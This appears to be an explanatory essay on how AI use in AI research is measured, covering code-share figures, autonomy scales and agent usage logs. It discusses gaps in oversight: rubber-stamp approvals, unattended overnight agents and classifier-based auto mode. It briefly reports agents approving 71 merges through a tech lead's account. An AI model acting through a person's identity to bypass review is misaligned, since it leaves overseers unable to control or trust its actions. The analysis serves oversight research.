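# Separating AI-Assisted from Autonomously Delegated Work in Measures of AI Use in AI Research

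## What AI usage figures count, and what they mix together

AI research automation is the share of the work of developing AI that AI systems do in place of people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, reports that the leading AI companies already use their own models, often before public release, to build better ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone. Much of what companies publish is raw volume, meaning counts of AI use that ignore how much a person contributed, such as the percentage of new code that AI wrote. These counts combine code from an engineer who accepts a suggested ending for a half-typed line with code from an engineer who hands an afternoon's work to an agent (an AI system that uses tools, such as running code, to carry out a task over many steps) and barely reads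 the result.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging the code), running them and analysing the results, which then suggest new ideas. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the eight researchers interviewed for the research group Epoch AI described planning as vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging as the slow part. Most usage figures concern code, so they cover the slow part of research and leave out the choice of what to try.

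### One task, done three ways

Owen showed the researchers a sample task, which was to replace an existing language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each word of a text to the others) with a "sparse" version that compares only some of the words, then train the altered model a little further and test it. One researcher had spent at least a month on variants of this task. An engineer with AI tools could do it in several ways.

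Inline suggestions are the oldest way engineers use AI to write code. When an engineer working on a model's code pauses while typing, the editor shows a possible continuation, and the engineer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. The engineer chooses the design and the order of the steps, and sees every fragment before it enters the file. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that engineers at the company accepted 37% of such suggestions. The figure counts only suggestions that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer was not typing. Even with suggestions this small, the paper observes, the author of the code "increasingly becomes a reviewer".

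In chat-assisted coding, the engineer describes a piece of the job, such as a function that makes each word attend only to its nearest neighbours, and the model returns thirty lines of code. The engineer reads them, pastes them into the file, renames a few things, runs the program and comes back with the error message. The pieces are bigger than inline suggestions, and the engineer may not understand all of the code, but nothing happens between messages unless the engineer does it. Inline suggestions and chat are both assisted work because a person directs each step and AI supplies suggestions, answers or drafts.

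In delegated work, a person sets a goal, and an agent chooses and carries out the steps. For example, an engineer writes a paragraph stating the goal and goes off to do something else. Over several hours, the agent reads the existing code, rewrites the attention mechanism, starts a training run, finds that it has crashed, fixes the fault, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that someone reviews and then merges or rejects. The engineer glances at the summary, sees that the tests pass and merges the change. It involved dozens of small decisions, most of which no person looked at. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out in 2024 that if an agent tries a method from a paper and reports a failure, the researcher has to guess whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

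Toner and colleagues chose not to draw a clean line between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them, arguing that research workflows mix the two in complex ways. That is true of many working days. An engineer may stop an agent after an hour, correct its course and finish the job by hand. But this seems a better reason to grade work by its mix of the two than to add everything into one total.

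### What the common measures record

Suppose the sparse-attention change is 10,000 characters of code, and the engineer does it once each way. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the values five common measures would give in each case.

| Measure | Inline suggestions | Chat | Agent, little review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Share of code written by AI | 50% | 0% or 80%, depending on whether pasted text counts | 100% |
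| Active users | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent hours | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 1 | 1, or several if the agent splits the job |

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so a token count records how much text went through the model. Delegated work inflates this count most, because an agent typically rereads its instructions, the relevant files and its own earlier output at each step. At 50,000 tokens per step, 200 steps use ten million tokens, even if the resulting change would fill only a few printed pages. Suggestions that the engineer ignores also add to the count. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, used this measure to show demand for a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, which handled almost 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as Gemini 3.0 had. That total doesn't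 show how much was conversation and how much was agents retrying failed steps.

A count of active users has nearly the opposite bias. It records how many people used a tool at least once in some period, often a month. Inline suggestions push it up, because they appear unasked and accepting one can be enough to make someone a user. Delegated work hardly moves it, because an engineer running twenty agents is still one user. NE Herald's *AI is writing 75% of Google's code* includes Google's report of a 40% quarterly rise in paid monthly active users of Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. That figure counts the people who used the product but doesn't measure what they did with it, and they may not have been generating code at all. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, analysed 1,110 written survey answers that Google engineers gave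 in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the answers were about generating code, looking for information, reviewing code or testing.

Agent hours, the total time that agents spend running, come closest to measuring delegated work because they exclude suggestions and chat. But an agent that is slow or stuck in a loop adds more hours than a fast one doing the same job, and ten agents running in parallel for an hour count as ten hours. The total is also the same whether the engineer watched and corrected the agent throughout or left it unattended.

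Pull request counts measure finished proposals for code changes, or only the accepted ones if the company counts just merged requests. Assisted work raises the count roughly as much as it speeds up the engineer. Delegated work can raise it much faster, because one person can have many agents opening pull requests at once. A company can also double its count by splitting each change into two pull requests.

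### The share of code written by AI

The remaining measure is the one that companies and newspapers quote most often, and it is the most ambiguous. A percentage of code needs a counting rule: which text belongs to AI, which text makes up the total, and at what moment to count. Companies rarely publish one. Google did in June 2024, when Chandra and Tabachnyk described the share as

accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + typed characters)

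where accepted characters are those that engineers took from AI suggestions. They left copied and pasted text out of the denominator. The formula has no term for characters that an engineer accepts and deletes a minute later. It gave 50%, all of it from inline completion, and Chandra and Tabachnyk presented it as a "rough measure of impact". They reported other tools separately. A feature that adapts pasted code to its surroundings accounted for about 2% of code in the editor, and engineers resolved more than 8% of code review comments with AI help.

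Small changes in the counting rule can greatly change the share of code attributed to AI. If an engineer types 3,000 characters, accepts 3,000 from inline suggestions and pastes 4,000 from a chat window, Google's 2024 formula gives 50%, because it excludes pasted text. The share is 70% if the pasted text counts as AI's work, and 30% if it counts only toward the total. If a colleague then merges a 30,000-character change that an agent wrote alone, the two engineers' combined share is about 93% when pasted text counts as AI's work, though the first engineer works exactly as before.

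Figures from different organisations are not directly comparable, even where they look alike. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets Google's number beside a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. Sonar asked 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and on average they estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Under that wording, a file that an engineer typed by hand with a lot of advice from a chatbot could count in full. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* cites an April 2025 remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who put AI's share at 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. That is a share of a different total from Google's new code or the code Sonar's respondents contributed.

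### Google's figure from 2024 to 2026

Four months after Google's engineers published a figure of 50%, Pichai told investors on the October 2024 earnings call that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google, which was then "reviewed and accepted by engineers", as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. The two figures probably rest on different counting rules, since AI use at Google is unlikely to have halved over a summer. A wider denominator could explain the drop, but Pichai's statement didn't explain how the share was calculated. The headline of McKenna (2024), *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, also dropped the word "new", which the article itself kept, and so turned a share of recent additions into a share of all Google's code.

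The AI-generated share of Google's new code then rose to 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The tools changed over the same period. Pichai now called the workflow "truly agentic", and NE Herald quotes his description of engineers "orchestrating autonomous digital task forces". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports his example, a complex code migration that agents and engineers together completed six times faster than they could have a year earlier. A migration moves existing software to a new system or format. It can produce a lot of new code while requiring few new ideas, so a few migrations can raise the share substantially.

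In both 2024 and 2026, Google said that engineers review what AI generates. For an inline suggestion, review means reading a line before pressing a key. For an agent's migration, it can mean approving a change to hundreds of files. The rise from 25% to 75% could have come from engineers accepting more suggestions, from agents writing whole changes, or from a counting rule that began at some point to include agents' output. Probably all three contributed, but the published numbers are not detailed enough to separate them. They also cover all new code at Google, including code for products that have little to do with AI research; the 2026 figures from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, are narrower. Chan and colleagues cite the 50% figure, without a counting rule, as a sign of how widely developers have adopted AI tools. It is adequate evidence of adoption, but not of how much research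 AI does unaided.

Pichai abandoned the figure in October 2026. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported on 22 October that Google had turned to measures of productivity and quality. Asked on the *Big Technology Podcast* to update the old 25%, Pichai said the number was now "like meaningless" because AI deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches. Dominguez, who quotes the exchange, reports that Pichai instead cited a one-third fall in rollbacks, which are merged changes that engineers later undo, in the four weeks since Gemini 4 Argon came out. Rollbacks are useful evidence about quality, but an agent's unread change that happens to run well leaves the count unchanged, just as a change that an engineer typed with care does.

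Pichai's complaint also points to a ceiling, since a share of code cannot exceed 100%. Once AI contributes to all the code, the percentage stops changing, even if engineers go from accepting single lines to merging whole changes unread.

### Faster typists or absent ones

A government hoping for warning of automated AI research would most want to know about that later change. A share of 75% could describe a laboratory whose engineers accept suggestions for three in every four characters and read each line, or one where agents write three in every four changes from start to finish while the engineers do other things. In the first laboratory, engineers write code faster, but the pace of research still depends on their attention. In the second, both of the worries that Toner and colleagues describe begin to apply, because people lose their understanding of how the research works and have less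 time to respond if progress speeds up. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme acceleration is, but Toner and colleagues take seriously a case in which it happens secretly inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems are in use. They also warn that better data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Still, outsiders now have little beyond what companies choose to release, and a legal duty to report AI use would improve on this only a little if a company could satisfy it with a single total.

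## Scales for grading how autonomous a piece of work was

To split a usage total into assisted and delegated work, a company needs a grade for each piece of work. That grade is an autonomy level: how much of the task AI decided and carried out without a person. Researchers have proposed scales for this since the 1970s, first for remotely controlled undersea vehicles and lately for AI agents. The scales disagree about quite ordinary jobs, largely because the word "autonomy" runs together four questions:

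- Who chose the goal?
- Who chose the steps?
- Who could step in during the work?
- Who checked the result?

An intervention is a person's correction, redirection or takeover while an agent is working. Review depth is how closely a person checks finished AI work before anyone uses it.

### A long script and a short investigation

Suppose an engineer writes a script that trains a small model forty times, changing one setting each time in a fixed order, and records the scores in a table. On Friday evening an agent starts the script. The runs take sixty hours, and nobody looks at them until Monday, when the engineer goes through the table line by line. The engineer chose the goal and every step and checked the result closely, so the work was autonomous only in the sense that it ran unattended.

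Later on Monday the engineer asks the agent whether anything in the table deserves a closer look. The agent picks one odd score out of the forty, guesses that duplicated training data caused it, runs a test and reports back. This takes ten minutes. The engineer watches throughout and then checks the answer, but the agent chose what to investigate and how.

The script run is 360 times as much autonomous work as the ten-minute investigation when measured by time, but the investigation is much more autonomous when measured by who made the choices. The investigation is also the better sign of research automation, since choosing what to look into is the planning that Owen's interviewees called vital. The script run matters more for oversight because nobody could have stopped the agent before Monday if it had departed from the script on Saturday night.

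*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related distinction between autonomy and agency. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. Under these definitions, the script run is highly autonomous but the investigation is not.

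Autonomy over goals and autonomy over steps also differ in real use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Sensemaker's *Coding agents reward expertise* reports that people made about 70% of planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of execution decisions. If a session had equal numbers of planning and execution decisions, Claude would make 55% of the total. An agent that made 55% of each kind would have the same total but far more control over the direction of the work. The study covered interactive sessions, so it probably provides little evidence about jobs that run overnight.

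### Ten levels of automation

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the form that later writers usually give it, the scale runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
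2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
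10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 1 to 4 differ in who comes up with options, levels 5 and 6 in how the person gives consent, and levels 7 to 9 in what the computer reports to the person afterwards. No level depends on who set the goal or on whether the person reads those reports, so an agent that writes a full log is at level 7 even if nobody opens it.

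A single autonomy score for a whole job also hides which parts the computer did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore assigns a separate level of automation to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An engineer who copies an error message into a chat window, reads the model's diagnosis and types in the fix has automated the analysis heavily and the other stages much less.

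Which stage of a task a computer takes over affects how well people perform. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people worked on a simulated control task at several levels of automation. While the automation worked, they performed best when it carried out the actions for them, but they then recovered worse when it failed. An engineer who has stopped writing code could plausibly have the same trouble when an agent's experiment goes wrong, although a 1999 simulation is only weak evidence for that.

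Sheridan himself was uneasy about the ten levels' success, and wrote in 2000 that people had "taken [them] more seriously than were expected". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, repeats the remark in a critique on STS Roundtable, where he argues that a single scale covers only cases where more automation means less human control. The script run is a counterexample because it needed no human labour for sixty hours, yet the engineer controlled it by fixing every step in advance.

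### The user's role, from operator to observer

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by what its user still has to do. They illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request (a report on generative AI's effect on the US economy), so that only the autonomy varies.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help. The agent may suggest search terms or finish lines of code, but it acts only when asked or after the user approves. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks and work in parallel. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences and expert advice, while the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take control directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom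 the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise affect the work.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's scale to sort companies' own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulators can work with such a scale. The same level name can mean different things in different scales. "Consultant" is level 3 in Feng's scale and refers to the person, but in the scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), as set out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it is level 2 and refers to the AI.

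The two scales also rest on different views of where autonomy comes from. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels to become possible as AI grows more capable. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still ask before every action. If they are right, a company's average level could jump because someone changed a default setting, without any improvement in the model. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, provides some support for this. It rates the AI's autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Among conversations served by the same model family, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.26 points higher than those in the company's chat and office products. People bring different work to different products, so design may not account for all of the gap.

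Two features of Feng's scale would cause problems in a measure of research automation. First, level 5 requires that the user have no means of giving input. A laboratory could leave every agent alone all night and truthfully report no level 5 work, because its engineers were able to intervene. Second, the scale defines the user as whoever made the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If one agent closely directed another, the second agent would be at level 1 even if no person was involved. A measure of research automation would therefore need to track the involvement of people rather than users.

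### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a newsletter post by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, was made for AI research, unlike Feng's scale and the 1978 one. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its closest entry to an AI researcher starts with a broad task, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. The post replaces that entry with more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, includes a group of tasks for monitoring training runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back to normal.

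Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the calls and stitches the pieces together |
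| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves |
| 5 | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

This rubric covers more of the four components than the older scales do. Ratings 2 and 4 include review, and rating 4 also includes intervention. The list also covers the choice of what to work on, so it can show when AI starts making choices that researchers used to make. The authors split a task wherever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times, and they gave the most detail on tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

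But the ratings describe types of task rather than individual pieces of work, and they are the authors' estimates, which they call quite subjective. The same type of task can involve very different amounts of delegation. Anthropic's June report found that a conversation producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. One rating for "write a blog post" would be wrong for at least one of these settings. A company could avoid this problem by applying the rubric to each job in its records, which is how the comparison below uses it.

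The paper also warns that future AI may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of today's human tasks would miss. For example, an AI that shares its findings directly with other AIs may never need to write a summary memo, so that task could keep a low rating for years without slowing progress.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index also divides conversations into automation and augmentation. The company has sorted conversations into five interaction types since its first report, according to its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Automation covers "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task such as translating a document, and "feedback loops", in which the user responds to Claude's work and Claude revises it. Augmentation covers the other three types, in which users learn something, refine a task together with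 Claude or get feedback on their own work.

The split between automated and augmented conversations doesn't match the line between delegated and assisted work, because it counts feedback loops as automated even though a person is still reading the output and asking for changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that 52% of conversations on Claude's website were augmented and 45% were automated, including 32% that were directive. That leaves about 13% for feedback loops, or nearly three in ten of the automated conversations. Directive conversations may also involve little delegation, since a task like translating a paragraph leaves few steps to choose.

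### The same three jobs on each scale

The differences are easiest to see in particular jobs, such as these three, one for each way of working on the sparse-attention task. In the first, the engineer accepts a one-line inline suggestion. In the second, the engineer reports one error after another in a chat and pastes in each fix until the program works. In the third, an agent carries out an experiment overnight, and the engineer merges it in the morning without reading it.

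The grades below apply the published definitions to these invented jobs, and someone else might move a few of them by one level.

| Scale | Accepted completion | Debugging chat | Overnight experiment, merged unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation (1–10) | 5 | 4 | 7 during the night, 5 at the merge |
| User's role (1–5) | 1, operator | 1, operator | 4, approver |
| Task rating (0–5) | 2 | 2 or 3 | 5 |
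| Automation or augmentation | No grade | Automation | Automation |

The completion ranks higher than the debugging chat on the ten-level scale because the editor inserts its suggestion once the engineer approves, whereas the engineer has to paste in the chat model's fix by hand. Yet the model did much more of the thinking in the chat, where it diagnosed a fault and worked out a repair. On the ten-level scale, inserting text counts the same as deciding what it should be, while the stage-by-stage version grades these separately.

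The completion and the overnight experiment both get a 5 if the grade describes the last step, when the AI's work enters the shared code, because in each case the computer proposes and a person approves. The scale doesn't distinguish between approving the completion after reading its one line and approving the experiment's several hundred lines without reading any. The approver level on Feng's scale, level 4, has the same problem, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open questions about it.

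The debugging chat's grade varies most between scales. It is at the bottom of Feng's scale, which gives a chatbot prompt as an example of level 1, but in the more autonomous half of Anthropic's division, where the repeated error reports make it a feedback loop. A company could therefore move all its debugging chats from the least autonomous category to the most autonomous one by choosing a different published scale, without misreporting anything. The completion has no grade in Anthropic's division because it isn't a conversation. Only the task rating puts all three jobs in roughly the order a reader of the descriptions would expect, and it relies a good deal on the grader's judgement to do so.

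### What agents may do and what they do

The overnight experiment is also ambiguous because the tool's design and its use fit different levels. Most coding agents let an engineer interrupt and edit the work at any time, which makes the tool a level 2 agent by design. The engineer went to bed, so in practice the job ran at level 4. Permitted autonomy is what the rules and the software allow an agent to do without a person, and exercised autonomy is what the agent did without one.

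A company could document how much autonomy it permits with a permission list, one of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. The list names important actions, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or accessing sensitive data. For each action, it gives the human approval or review required, if any, and notable exceptions. A hypothetical entry could let agents start training runs below a certain cost without asking, but require a researcher's approval above it. Chan and colleagues rate the list as moderately to highly feasible because companies that use agents for research must already make these decisions. The list is also hard to inflate by running more agents, because it doesn't measure the volume of work.

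The list can overstate or understate how much autonomy AI has in practice. It overstates autonomy when a team is allowed to let agents launch training runs unasked but still watches every launch because a failed run is expensive. It understates autonomy when the rules require a person to approve each merge, but that person approves forty in fifteen minutes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, noting that exceptions may be easy to get and approval may be perfunctory. To measure use in practice, they propose a separate survey that would ask researchers what part AI played in high-stakes decisions and what oversight it had. However, researchers may prefer to understate how much they left to AI.

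Feng and colleagues propose a similar "autonomy certificate" for whole agents, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting. They also give a good reason not to put much weight on small differences in permission: a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses much the same risks as a level 4 agent that can do so after one click from its user. This suggests that a warning system should collect both permission lists and records of exercised autonomy. A change in the permission list shows that a company has decided to trust its agents with more, possibly before they do much with it. Records of exercised autonomy show whether humans still do anything meaningful when the list requires their approval.

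### Whether levels are numbers

Anthropic averages autonomy levels. For example, its June report found that conversations producing scripts and code snippets scored an average of 0.53 points higher on the five-point scale in Claude Code than in the chat and office products. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5, but the labels only establish an order, so the equal spacing is a convention.

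The numbers assigned to the levels can determine which laboratory has the higher average. Suppose every job in one laboratory is at level 3, while another has half its jobs at level 2 and half at level 4. Both average 3. If the levels are instead numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, which keeps their order, the first laboratory still averages 3 but the second averages 3.5. With 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8, which also keeps the order, the first averages 6 and the second 5.5, so the ranking reverses even though the work is the same.

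The share of work at or above a given level and the median level both keep their meaning under any relabelling of this kind. "Thirty percent of merged changes were at level 4 or higher" means the same thing whatever numbers stand for the levels. Epoch AI's suggestion of tracking the fraction of research tasks that are automated also has this advantage. However, that fraction depends on how finely the research is split into tasks, and it counts a routine write-up as heavily as a decision about a major training run.

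Ranking jobs by autonomy is also partly a matter of choice. Each job can be written as four digits, for the goal, the steps, the chance to step in, and the check, with 0 where a person had that part and 1 where no person did. The weekend script is 0010 and the ten-minute investigation is 1100. Each scores higher than the other on at least one component, so neither is plainly more autonomous. The overnight experiment, 0111, scores higher than the script on every component where they differ, but it can't be ranked against the investigation because the engineer chose its goal. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also starts with four dimensions, which are kinds of authority, and then combines them into five levels. Anyone who combines dimensions this way has to decide whether choosing the goal outranks working unwatched. It would for someone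 tracking how much research AI does, but not for someone worried about an agent misbehaving overnight.

So it seems better to record the four components separately and derive a level from them once the purpose is known. A single weighted total needs numerical values as well as an order, and those values have to come from something measured outside the scale, such as the time a person spent on the job.

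## Reading autonomy from usage logs

The practical source of data on autonomy is the log that a coding agent writes as it works, because no company will fill in four components by hand for every job its agents do. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a company can export each prompt, model request and tool call (a single action, such as editing a file or running a command), with times and identifiers. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026) describes a similar log for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The listed events don't include an autonomy level, so the company has to derive one, and each step of the derivation can introduce errors.

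### From events to a grade

Suppose the engineer with the sparse-attention task hands it to an agent at the end of the day. An invented log of the job, much shortened, could look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:02 | Prompt: make the attention sparse, train, test |
| 18:03–18:20 | 11 tool calls; the engineer approves each one |
| 18:21 | Permission mode changes to automatic approval |
| 18:21–23:40 | 410 tool calls, 260 of them by two subagents |
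| 21:05 | Prompt: check whether the training run has crashed |
| 08:55 | Prompt: open a pull request |
| 08:57 | 1 tool call, which opens the pull request |

The company first groups these events into a session by their session identifier. Clearing the conversation creates a new identifier, while resuming an old conversation keeps the old one, so a session can be part of a job or several jobs in a row. If the engineer had cleared the conversation just before 08:55, the log would contain a long unattended session and a two-minute supervised one. The company could still link them through the pull request, which contains the code changes the agent saved overnight.

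The next step is to link subagents, which the first agent starts to do parts of the job, to the person who began the work. Anthropic's developer guide explains that Claude Code nests a subagent's activity under the tool call that started it, so the whole chain of delegation appears as one trace. Without that link, the 260 subagent calls would look like two jobs that nobody started or, if the first agent's instructions counted as prompts, like two closely directed jobs. This matters for a lot of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and 48% of the Claude Code sessions used at least one subagent.

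The account at the top of the chain may not identify a person either. When people use Claude in a shared chat channel, it works under one identity for the whole organisation. An agent can also act through someone's account. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a financial technology startup where, for 71 of 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the tech lead's account.

The company then counts what people did. The example log has three prompts, but the engineer typed only two, because Claude Code also logs a prompt when it starts a turn on its own, as it did at 21:05. The engineer approved 11 tool calls and interrupted none. The log shows no human events for the 14 hours and 34 minutes from 18:21 to 08:55, and the agent worked for the first 5 hours and 19 minutes of that time.

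Finally, the company classifies the session. A simple rule might call a session delegated if the agent worked for at least thirty minutes and took at least fifty actions between two human events. This session would qualify easily. Such a rule takes little compute and is consistent, but it only measures whether a person was active. It doesn't measure who chose the goal or the steps, because that information is in the conversation text, which Claude Code leaves out of the export unless the company chooses to include it.

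A person or a model then has to read the text. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session, sort them into planning and execution, and attribute each to Claude or the user. For the overnight job, such a model could fill in the first two of the four digits as 0 and 1, since the engineer set the goal and the agent chose the steps. The event counts would make the third digit 1. The fourth would stay blank, because any checking the engineer did happened outside the tool.

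### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used both event counts and model grading. It analysed interactive Claude Code sessions, including 500,000 to study why work stopped, and 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other organisations use to build Claude into their own software.

For Claude Code, the basic unit was the turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Most turns were short. The median was around 45 seconds, and it had moved only between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The change was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds. The study's main behavioural signals moved as follows:

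| Signal | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile turn | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
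| Interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The longest turns lengthened smoothly over time. Anthropic points out that better models alone should have produced a jump with each release, so the smooth rise suggests that regular users were also coming to trust the agent with more ambitious work. Among the company's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

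Auto-approval and interruptions both rose as users gained experience, because they supervised the agent differently. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong. The agent also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches.

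For the API data, Claude read the surrounding conversation and rated the autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10. A low score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic set no criteria for the individual scores, which it averaged over clusters of similar actions. Small, well-defined jobs such as restaurant bookings and minor code changes averaged 3 to 4. Submitting machine learning models to data science competitions, the published example closest to AI research, averaged above 6. But routine checks that a computer system was running properly averaged 8.0. Like the weekend script, such checks run unattended but are poor evidence of research automation.

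Claude also judged that 73% of calls had some human involvement and that 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. People were involved in 87% of calls on simple tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. This gap is worrying for anyone tracking research automation, because the complex tasks more closely resemble research. It may partly reflect the impracticality of approving every step of a job with hundreds of steps.

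### How honest signals go wrong

All of these signals can mislead even if nobody tries to manipulate them. Turn length, like agent hours, falls when models get faster. Anthropic sells a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. In that mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generation would take 18 minutes, with just as little human involvement. Running subagents in parallel also shortens turns, while slow tests lengthen them. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code logs using data from the engineering analytics company Jellyfish, found an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another that checked on a job every ten minutes and produced nothing.

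The top percentile also has the problem that it depends on who else is using the tool. Suppose users take a million turns in a month and 1,000 of those last longer than 45 minutes. If newcomers add another million short turns the next month, the 99.9th percentile becomes the length of the 2,000th longest turn, which is under 45 minutes, even though the experienced users have changed nothing. Something like this may have happened in early 2026, when Anthropic's figure declined somewhat after mid-January while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. For a warning system, the total hours that agents spend in long unattended turns would be a better statistic, since new users with short turns don't lower it.

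Later studies find the same general pattern in turn lengths but report different numbers. Baumann and colleagues found a median of about 20 seconds for Claude Code turns and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its formula adds one minute to the gap between a turn's first and last active minutes, so even a ten-second turn counts as a minute, and any idle time within the gap is included. Two laboratories could report quite different turn lengths for identical work if they defined a turn differently.

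Auto-approval is weak evidence that nobody was paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 57% watched an agent's output after delegating a task and stepped in when needed. Their most common reason for stepping in, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. An engineer who watches for an hour and finds nothing to correct leaves the same log as one who was away.

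Manual approval is weak evidence of attention, too. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of permission prompts, and over time they stop looking closely at what they approve. Partly for this reason, the company built auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on three of its subscription plans would run this way from 14 August 2026. The new default probably caused a sharp drop in manual approvals at that date. Counts from other tools also depend on their design. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once.

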